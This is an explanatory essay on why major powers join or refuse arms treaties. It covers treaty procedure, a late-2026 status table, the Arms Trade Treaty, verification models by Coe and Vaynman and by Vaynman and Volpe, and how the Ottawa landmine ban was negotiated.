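# Why some weapons treaties fail to attract major powers: landmines, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

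## What joining an arms treaty means, and which major powers have joined what

In an arms treaty, states agree to give up a weapon or to limit how they build, test, sell or use it. Some treaties include almost every country. The treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, has 193 member states. Others lack the states with the largest armed forces. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. About 160 states belong to it, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. No treaty limits cyber weapons. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Talks on them in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

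People who complain that "the major powers" stay out of such treaties usually mean six states: the four just named, the United Kingdom and France. Their record is more mixed than the complaint suggests, and much of it consists of partial steps, such as signing a treaty but never ratifying it.

### How a state joins, and how it leaves

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First it signs, which shows that it approves of the text and may go on to join. Later, often after its legislature has agreed, it ratifies by sending a formal document to the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official register (the UN Secretary-General, for most of the treaties discussed below). Ratification makes the state a party, bound by the treaty once it is in force.

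Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, a state that signs a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This duty is limited, but it explains why a government would bother to disown a signature. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) therefore simplifies slightly when it defines "signed" as accepting a treaty "without a legal commitment".

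A state can take decades to ratify a treaty it has signed. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate injury. The UN's register entry for it, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, shows that the United States signed in 1982 and ratified in 1995, while Afghanistan signed in 1981 and ratified in 2017. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed more than forty years ago and have still not ratified.

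A state that did not sign a treaty in time can accede to it, a single step that is as binding as signature followed by ratification. The CCW was open for signature for only twelve months, so Israel joined by accession in 1995. China and France acceded to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the first signatures, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

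A treaty generally binds only its parties. When the United States signed the CCW, it stated that the prohibitions were "new contractual rules" that would bind a state only after it had ratified or acceded, except for provisions that merely restated existing law. That exception reflects customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states in general follow them and regard them as obligatory. A treaty rule can become custom over time, but this requires broad practice, and a state that has objected all along can usually argue that the custom does not bind it.

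A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state. When the United States accepted the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons in January 2009, it reserved the right to use these weapons against military targets inside concentrations of civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less damage than the alternatives. The rules allow no such exception for incendiaries dropped from the air. According to Denmark's reply in the United Nations register, the United States had explained that the reservation was meant for very specific cases, such as a biological weapons plant where only high heat would destroy the toxins.

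Denmark, Austria, France, Germany and several other states objected that the US reservation was contrary to the purpose of the rules. Germany complained that it left a military commander to decide whether the rules applied at all. Austria appealed to customary law "as codified in" the Vienna Convention, a careful choice of words because the United States has signed that convention but never ratified it. The rules still took effect between the United States and the objectors, so the United States counts as a party, though on terms that some of its allies consider improper.

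Some treaties forbid reservations, including the Ottawa treaty, as the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization* page notes. Several Ottawa members got some of the same reassurance by filing declarations of how they interpret the text. In its declaration, recorded in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the UK states that merely taking part in operations alongside the forces of a non-member that uses mines is not forbidden "assistance". Canada, Australia, Poland and the Czech Republic made similar declarations. These declarations mattered to members of a military alliance whose strongest army had stayed outside the ban.

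Leaving is lawful if the state follows the treaty's procedure. Under the Ottawa treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but not while the departing state is in an armed conflict, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. The UN's published total of 166 parties still includes all five. Ukraine, which is at war, could not leave this way and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members replied that the treaty does not permit suspension.

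A state can also revoke its ratification of a treaty but remain a signatory, as Russia did in 2023 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it had ratified in 2000.

### Who gets a veto

How much influence a major power has over a treaty depends heavily on the rules of the room in which states write it. The CCW shows one extreme. It is a framework with five protocols attached:

- Protocol I bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.
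- Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps (states tightened it in 1996).
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

A state joining the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must accept at least two of its five protocols; the rest are optional. The United States at first accepted only Protocols I and II. France did not accept Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, until 2002. Israel still has not accepted Protocols III and V, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The same list shows all six major powers as parties to all five protocols.

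The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This applies both to the wording of a new protocol and to the earlier decision to start negotiating one. A major power can therefore block a proposal just by objecting, even without allies or a convincing argument. Small states have the same formal right, but a small state that blocks alone comes under pressure that a large one can withstand.

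The need for consensus had already weakened the convention in 1980. West Germany proposed a committee of experts to check alleged violations, and France co-sponsored the idea. The United States said that it had strongly supported special procedures on compliance. But the conference could not agree, and the convention gave members no way to verify one another's compliance. Italy regretted the proposal's failure, though its delegate thought that the conference had probably achieved the most that was feasible in the circumstances. That seems fair, and consensus tends to produce texts weak enough for every country to join.

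The Ottawa treaty, by contrast, was negotiated outside the standing UN forums by governments that wanted a total ban. Their conference in Oslo in September 1997 could take decisions by a two-thirds vote. Under such rules, a major power has one vote and can try to persuade other governments, but its only other option is to stay out. The resulting treaty is far stricter than the CCW's mine protocol, and four of the six major powers have not joined it.

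When states block a treaty in a body that works by consensus, its supporters can take it to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 1996, India blocked the test ban treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions, in the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where 158 states voted in favour, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exporting conventional weapons, took a similar route. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

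Even after a treaty is adopted by vote, its text may let individual states block it from taking effect. The nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, including every nuclear-armed state. Thirty years on, nine of the 44 have not ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), so it is still not in force. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and was in force by the end of 2014.

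### Where the major powers stand

This section covers nine of the main arms treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban those weapons completely. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over an area. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it. The other four are the CCW, the Ottawa treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty and the test ban. Israel and Pakistan are included alongside the six major powers because both have large arsenals and have declined to join many of these treaties.

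**Status in late 2026**

| Treaty | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom | France | India | Israel | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation (1968) | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Biological Weapons (1972) | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Outside | Bound |
| CCW (1980) | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
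| Chemical Weapons (1993) | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Signed | Bound |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996, not in force) | Signed | Signed; ratification revoked 2023 | Signed | Ratified | Ratified | Outside | Signed | Outside |
| Ottawa, landmines (1997) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Bound | Bound | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Cluster Munitions (2008) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Bound | Bound | Outside | Outside | Outside |
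| Arms Trade (2013) | Signed; disowned 2019 | Outside | Bound | Bound | Bound | Outside | Signed | Outside |
| Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

"Outside" means a state has neither signed nor joined the treaty. The test ban row uses "ratified" instead of "bound" because that treaty is not in force and so does not yet bind anyone as a party. "Bound" does not show how much of a treaty a state has accepted. In the CCW row, for example, Israel has the same entry as France, although Israel has not joined some of the protocols.

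All six major powers are parties to the biological and conventional weapons conventions and to the chemical weapons convention, which allows inspections of their facilities. None of the six has signed or ratified the nuclear ban. They differ on the other treaties. Of the nine treaties in total, the UK and France have ratified eight, China is a party to five, the United States and Russia to four each, and India to three.

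Great-power status alone does not easily explain the British and French columns. Both states have nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, and both send forces abroad, yet they ratified the landmine treaty eight days apart in July 1998, while the other four stayed out. Nor does a general dislike of treaties among some governments easily explain the rows. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but accepted the far more intrusive chemical convention in the same year, 1997. An explanation has to account for differences between weapons and between states facing the same weapon.

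The three conventions in the table that all six powers have joined came out of bodies that worked by consensus. At least one of the six has stayed out of each of the five treaties that states made by vote or over somebody's objection. Voting may drive major powers away to some extent, since a government that has lost a vote on the text has less reason to sign it. But resistance from major powers also leads to voting. Campaigners and sympathetic governments leave a consensus forum because somebody in it is blocking them, so the treaties that states end up voting on are mostly ones that a powerful state had already decided to resist. That state might well have stayed out under any procedure.

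### The Arms Trade Treaty: two powers passing each other

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional arms but does not ban any weapon. Before approving an export, a government must assess the risk that the buyer will use the arms to violate human rights or the laws of war. The exporting government makes much of this judgement itself, which makes the treaty one of the less demanding for a major power to join. China joined in 2020, but the United States, which signed in 2013, said in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify.

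The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) in 2013 and signed it that September, under President Obama. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, opposed the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. In April 2019 President Trump said that he would revoke the signature. That July, Washington told the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from having signed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China condemns 'bullying' as it joins UN arms trade treaty*. Under the Vienna Convention, this notice ended the limited duty the United States had as a signatory. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page still lists the United States among the signatories, with a note that it "no longer intends to become a party".

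China had abstained in the 2013 vote. It deposited its accession on 6 July 2020, about a year after the American letter, and became a party 90 days later, on 4 October, according to Control Arms' *China joins the ATT* (2020). China was then the world's fifth-largest arms exporter. Its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that the accession showed China's "resolve and sincerity" in upholding arms control and multilateralism. According to China Daily (2020), he added that unilateralism had become the source of trouble in the world. He also complained of "a certain country" without naming it.

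China abstained in 2013 and joined in 2020, although the treaty's text had not changed. The timing makes it plausible that a good part of the attraction was the contrast with Washington, but no internal Chinese document is available to confirm this or rule it out. In the United States, a change of president was enough to change the government's position, which suggests that states can hold positions on treaties less firmly than talk of "national interests" implies.

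The number of parties to a treaty is a poor measure of how much of an activity it covers. The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties by August 2026, according to *Arms Trade Treaty Status of Participation* by Solmirano (2026), the head of the treaty's secretariat. The parties include 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters but account for less than half of the world's arms trade, mainly because the United States, by far the largest exporter, is not among them.

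### What official reasons can and cannot show

Governments nearly always give reasons for joining or refusing a treaty, and those reasons make up much of the available evidence. They reliably show how a state justifies its decision, but they may not show what motivated it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of why great powers negotiate arms limits, Maurer points out that states often use such talks to pursue their own competitive agendas "all in the name of peace". Maurer does not think this makes the talks a sham. An agreement can serve both peace and one side's advantage, and many have, so the language of peace is a poor guide to which purpose carried more weight.

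China's statements on signing two arms treaties did not predict whether it would ratify them. When it signed the CCW in 1981, it objected that the lack of any provision for "supervision or verification" weakened the convention, but it ratified seven months later anyway. The 1996 test ban treaty did include detailed verification measures. In its declaration on signing, preserved in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, China endorsed those measures but warned against their abuse, including through espionage. It also promised "active measures" to promote ratification, but thirty years later it has not ratified the treaty.

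In one paragraph of that declaration, China states that as long as other countries keep huge arsenals and plan for first use, its "supreme national interests" require it to ensure that its own weapons are safe, reliable and effective. This paragraph is probably better evidence of China's reasons than the rest of the declaration, because admitting a military need is slightly embarrassing in a text otherwise devoted to disarmament, and because it fits what China has done since.

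Israel's position on chemical weapons is harder to interpret. It signed the convention in 1993 but has never ratified it. Israel's *National Statement* (2025) to the organisation that runs the treaty says that the country "shares the values, norms and goals" of the convention. A member could say the same, and the sentence alone does not explain why Israel has not joined.

Not every official reason for staying out of a treaty is a pretext. A government that states its objection on record gives negotiators something specific to address. If they address it and the state joins, the objection was probably real, while a new objection suggests that the first may have been a pretext.

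## Why states refuse limits on weapons: the main explanations

Because official reasons can be pretexts, scholars look for explanations that predict which limits a state will refuse. Five come up repeatedly:

- The weapon is too useful. The states that rely on it most should refuse a ban, and should soften once they have a substitute.
- Nobody can check compliance safely. States should accept limits on weapons that they can watch from outside, and refuse limits that would need inspectors in sensitive places.
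- States join only treaties that ask little of them. Major powers should join bans on weapons they have already abandoned and avoid bans that would change their plans.
- The negotiating procedure excludes their terms. A state that refuses a ban written by vote should accept a comparable limit in a forum where it has a veto.
- Domestic ratification blocks them. Governments should sign treaties and then get stuck, and only in countries where the legislature can defy the government.

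The explanations overlap. A useful weapon makes a ban more demanding, for instance, and also gives opponents in a legislature something to say.

### Usefulness

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, opens with the American naval officer Alfred Mahan's remark at the 1899 Hague peace conference that people had always called new weapons barbarous, but armed forces had eventually adopted them anyway. Watts reviews weapons from poison and the crossbow to submarines, landmines and nuclear weapons, and concludes that some are "regulation-tolerant" and others "regulation-resistant". He names six qualities that help to tell them apart: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility (roughly, whether doctors can cope with the wounds), disruptiveness and notoriety.

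These are mostly qualities of the weapon, so they do little to explain why Britain gave up a type of mine that India kept. Effectiveness is the exception, since a minefield is more useful to a country with a long, hostile land border than to an island. But anyone who explains a refusal by the weapon's effectiveness needs separate evidence of it, such as war plans, recent use or spending on substitutes, because inferring effectiveness from the refusal itself would be circular.

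The test is even harder to apply when a weapon's effectiveness is uncertain. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the scheme to autonomous weapons and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. He judged that resistance prevailed, especially because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. So states may oppose regulating a weapon if they think it might be effective, even before they know that it is.

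*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that arming is costly and that rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the outcome that arming would produce. On this view, a weapon's usefulness cannot fully explain why a state refuses a mutual limit, because the other side gives up something useful too. This argument is strongest when the rivals can compensate each other for unequal losses. A ban open to every country on the same terms usually offers no such compensation.

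### Treaties that ask little

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters because states mostly keep their treaties with little of it. The paper compares their reasoning to that of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces.

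States also choose their treaties. Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and they argue that most treaties are shallow. Deeper treaties increase the temptation to cheat, so they need harsher punishment. In their illustrative model of two states with 100 percent tariffs, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

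States can enforce agreements on tariffs or missiles reasonably well by retaliating in kind. This works badly for a humanitarian ban, because members are unlikely to respond to one state's use of a forbidden weapon by using it themselves. If Downs and colleagues are right that agreements requiring states to change more need stronger enforcement, such bans should attract mainly states that would have to change little to comply.

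This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Some cases also don't fit it. The Arms Trade Treaty required little of the United States, which disowned its signature anyway, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both superpowers to destroy weapons they had deployed. The explanation still seems sound as a tendency, and some writers have based practical advice on a similar idea. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the CCW's 1996 mine protocol to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to win compliance from the United States, China and Russia.

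### Procedure and ratification

Resistance from major powers also leads to votes, so a fair test of the effect of procedure compares one state's response to limits on the same weapon in two forums. Mines allow this comparison because both the CCW's mine protocol and the Ottawa ban limit them. All six major powers accepted the protocol, but it is also much weaker than the ban, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of procedure from that of the treaty's demands.

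The number of states negotiating may also matter. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that compromises get harder to find as more parties join a negotiation. In a treaty open to all, each member accepts a general standard and gets no specific concession from a particular rival. They recommend that the United States use open treaties when the problem is widely shared and compliance is a small burden, and negotiate with an adversary directly when the main aim is to restrain that adversary.

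The difficulty of ratification mainly explains American refusals, because the US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. This explanation fits the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, which presidents signed but the Senate never approved. It fits the landmine ban less well because no president signed it, although a president who expects the Senate to reject a treaty may not bother to sign. It does not explain China's refusals, because China's legislature does not defy its leaders. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an arms control deal that a significant faction in Congress would not oppose.

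Coe and Vaynman think this opposition is largely a symptom of disagreement over monitoring. In their account, American hawks want monitoring close enough to catch any cheating, the other side won't accept it, and this leads to a fight in the Senate. That describes the quarrels over Soviet missiles well. The Arms Trade Treaty is a counterexample, because the gun lobby fought it for reasons unrelated to foreign inspectors.

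### When a deal can hold without inspections

Fear that a rival will cheat seems an obvious obstacle to arms control. The rival can relieve that fear by allowing inspections, and Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so often refuse to do so.

Their model has two states. One might arm in secret. The other watches it and can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. In a deal, the first state agrees not to arm and the second makes concessions on whatever the two are disputing. Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so that the watching state relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal can then hold only if

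δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what a cheat stands to lose and the right side is what it stands to gain. The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. At 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the new weapons.
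- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the value that the two states would otherwise waste on arming or fighting. It is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward.
- k is the cost of one period of investment in arms.
- W is what the cheat can expect from the future once it has the weapons.
- V is what it can expect if the other side catches it and the deal collapses.

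The bracket on the left is the total chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because intelligence detects the attempt first. On the right, the cheating state spends k for a chance λ of gaining W − V.

As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, S = 2, k = 0.05 and W − V = 4. If arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, the temptation on the right-hand side is 0.31 and the deal holds as long as τ is at least about 0.08, so quite poor intelligence is enough. If arming succeeds with probability 0.4, the temptation rises to 1.39 and τ must be at least about 0.62.

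This comparison holds the other values fixed. In the full model, S and V would change along with λ, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

The required detection also depends on how much a state gains by cheating, W − V. With λ still at 0.4, cutting that gain from 4 to 3 lowers the required detection from 0.62 to about 0.29. A few hidden nuclear bombs matter far more when the other side has none, so Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and does not look like its civilian counterpart.

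### The ceiling that security sets

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the state that might arm can admit inspectors, which makes arming easier to detect and so raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The watching state would spot cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

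Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with a treaty. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The more intrusive the inspections, the better the inspecting state expects to do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep to the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this, so it will not allow inspections to go beyond that point.

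An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than that, there is no deal. This problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, should be worst for small weapons that states can make in many places, and for secretive states whose weapons sites hold other secrets.

Outside inspectors could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust them to be impartial and to keep each state's secrets from its rivals.

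The model implies, controversially, that hostile intentions need not prevent a deal. With enough monitoring, even a state that wants to overturn the existing order can save money by agreeing not to arm. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues nearly the reverse. He believes Russia and China are building up their forces precisely to displace the United States, so no meaningful limit could serve both sides. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least.

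This is too strong as a general rule, since the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements while each regarded the other as its main enemy. But Trachtenberg also argues that Moscow used those agreements to seek a one-sided advantage, which is harder to dismiss. In the model, a deal leaves both sides better off than no deal, but governments may doubt that a particular draft would do so.

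### The evidence from Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries, beginning with Iraq and the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

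The tapes make Iraq's case strong evidence that the trade-off exists, but it is weaker evidence about why states stay out of treaties, because Iraq was resisting demands its opponents had imposed after defeating it.

The naval conferences between the world wars are closer to ordinary treaty-making. The great powers agreed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 to limit large warships, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns.

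The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied supervisors had checked Germany's forces after 1919, and even the French admitted the system had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned that they might discover how far stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

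This is probably the best of the cases, because the states and the period are the same and only the weapons differ. It also shows an established power refusing inspection because it was weak, with no sign that it meant to cheat. Coe and Vaynman considered a rival explanation, that states limited offensive weapons but not defensive ones. They found little support for it in the records, partly because each government described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

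In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked their own inspection proposal because Soviet visitors might have learned about US warheads. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and had no inspections. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to satellites, which could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited what satellites could count.

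The appendix also mentions, in a footnote, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. This point deserves more attention, because a state that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze however good the monitoring is. By the 1970s, the two arsenals were roughly equal.

The United States and the Soviet Union held two rounds of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Both sides thought inspections were necessary because the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. The United States lost enthusiasm for its own proposal as it considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would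 have opened even a breakfast cereal plant to inspection.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers proposed a narrower plan in which inspectors would monitor the exit of a single missile factory with an X-ray sensor. The sensor could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by the dimensions of the second stage, without anyone opening the canister.

Soviet leaders were also changing their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding incompetence. The INF treaty followed in 1987.

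Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a severe trade-off becoming a mild one. The sensor supports their interpretation because it reduced what inspectors could learn. The change in Moscow is more ambiguous evidence, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted agreements, and a leader who wants an agreement may well decide that inspections are harmless. Weisiger argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and the INF case fits that order at least as well as it fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

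Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Twenty-four technologies in four groups

Three rivalries are a small sample for a general theory. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to cover every technology that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. They counted 24 and scored each as high or low on two qualities.

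The first quality is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. This depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert civilian versions. When distinguishability is low, states must look harder to catch cheating. The second quality is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who looks at one weapon also learns about many other things.

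Some technologies changed group over time, so the 24 yield 29 episodes.

| | Niche | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects. 2 episodes: long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology | Modest prospects, with intelligence or restricted inspections. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and conventional explosives |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone". 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

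In the dead zone, states need close inspection but cannot accept it. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had failed to reach agreements there in almost every case, and they expect artificial intelligence to fall in the same zone.

The most detailed example is anti-satellite weapons. Early satellites did few jobs, and American analysts could tell scientific ones from possible weapons. In 1967 the superpowers joined the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verification. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck it.

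Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban and that inspections would reveal too much about American satellites.

The earlier documents are more persuasive than a report like that, which could be a pretext because it came from an administration explaining why it did not want a treaty. In 1977, when President Carter's officials were preparing to seek a ban, they were already telling one another that verification would be extremely difficult. In June 1979, while their talks on satellites were making no progress, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which covered missiles they could tell apart from civilian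 rockets. General hostility between them cannot easily explain why they reached agreement on missiles but not on satellites.

### How much weight the coding can bear

Vaynman and Volpe took sensible precautions. They published a codebook, included every technology that met their definition, and left out components such as microprocessors, even though most of these would have appeared to support their theory further. They also say that technology does not determine outcomes.

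Still, the same two people drew up the list, scored the technologies and judged what had gone wrong in the negotiations. When a technology's attributes pointed to different outcomes, they decided which mattered more. The groups that matter most to the theory are also small, with two episodes where prospects for limits should be best and five where they should be worst, so rescoring one or two would change the overall pattern.

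Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the "dead zone," where their theory predicts that arms control will fail, yet the Biological Weapons Convention exists and all six major powers belong to it. They count this case as support because the convention has serious verification problems. That is fair if the theory is about whether states can design a well-monitored agreement, but if it is about whether states will join a ban, its prediction was wrong.

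The other decision is to treat missiles as hard to distinguish before 1970 and easy to distinguish from then on, a change that falls between the failed freeze and SALT I. US intelligence estimates provide independent evidence for the change. One from 1962 described Soviet space and military rockets as sharing boosters and launch sites, while by the 1971 estimate analysts could easily tell them apart. But Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the change had little to do with better satellites, which Coe and Vaynman credit. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and because they explain the same pair of negotiations in different ways, the pair does not strongly confirm either explanation.

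The scheme is more convincing as a guide to what negotiators will find difficult than as a forecast of which treaties will exist. It also doesn't predict which states will join, because it scores technologies, not states.

### Whether verification can explain the landmine refusals

Concerns about verification poorly explain why states refused the Ottawa treaty. The treaty relies mainly on members' own reports about their stocks and has no routine inspections, so joining it exposes few secrets. Fear of inspectors cannot have been the main reason, least of all for the United States, which accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same year it refused the mine ban.

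Weak verification seems a poor explanation for the United States' refusal to join the landmine treaty. About 160 states found the treaty's verification sufficient, including Britain and France, which guard military secrets as closely as anyone. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between open societies, but Britain and the United States are both open, so this does not explain why only Britain joined. Vaynman and Volpe list conventional explosives, which would seem to include mines, among the technologies that states have limited without inspections.

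Under the model, mines should be an easy case for arms control. A hidden stock of mines would rarely change the balance between two armies the way a hidden nuclear weapon would, so W − V is small and states should need little ability to detect cheating.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Mines are small and easy to hide, so a government with a tense border might refuse to give up its own without firm proof that its neighbour had done the same. How much proof it wants will depend on how useful it thinks mines are in a war, so this explanation still depends partly on usefulness. Better inspections would help only if the neighbour joined the treaty. India could not use the Ottawa treaty to check Pakistan's mines, because Pakistan has not joined it either.

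## The Ottawa landmine treaty: how it was made and why the largest armies stayed out

If some states refused to ban mines because they found them useful, the negotiations should show it. Governments negotiated over mines twice between 1995 and 1997, first in a forum where any government could block a text and then in one where none could. Many governments put on record what they wanted to keep.

### A modest protocol, then a ban

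In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. At France's suggestion, the CCW's members held a review conference to strengthen its 1980 mine protocol, meeting in several sessions from September 1995 to 3 May 1996. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already called for a total ban. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), written during the talks, reported that governments usually argued either that their own mines already complied with the protocol or that the protocol should be changed to allow them.

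The amended protocol requires all anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for ordinary detectors to find. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves after a set time, with a backup that disables any that fail to do so. Armies may still lay long-lived mines by hand if they fence, mark and guard the minefield, and whoever lays mines must clear them when the fighting ends. States that could not meet the technical standards at once had up to nine years to comply. These rules required little change from an army that guarded a fixed border with fenced minefields.

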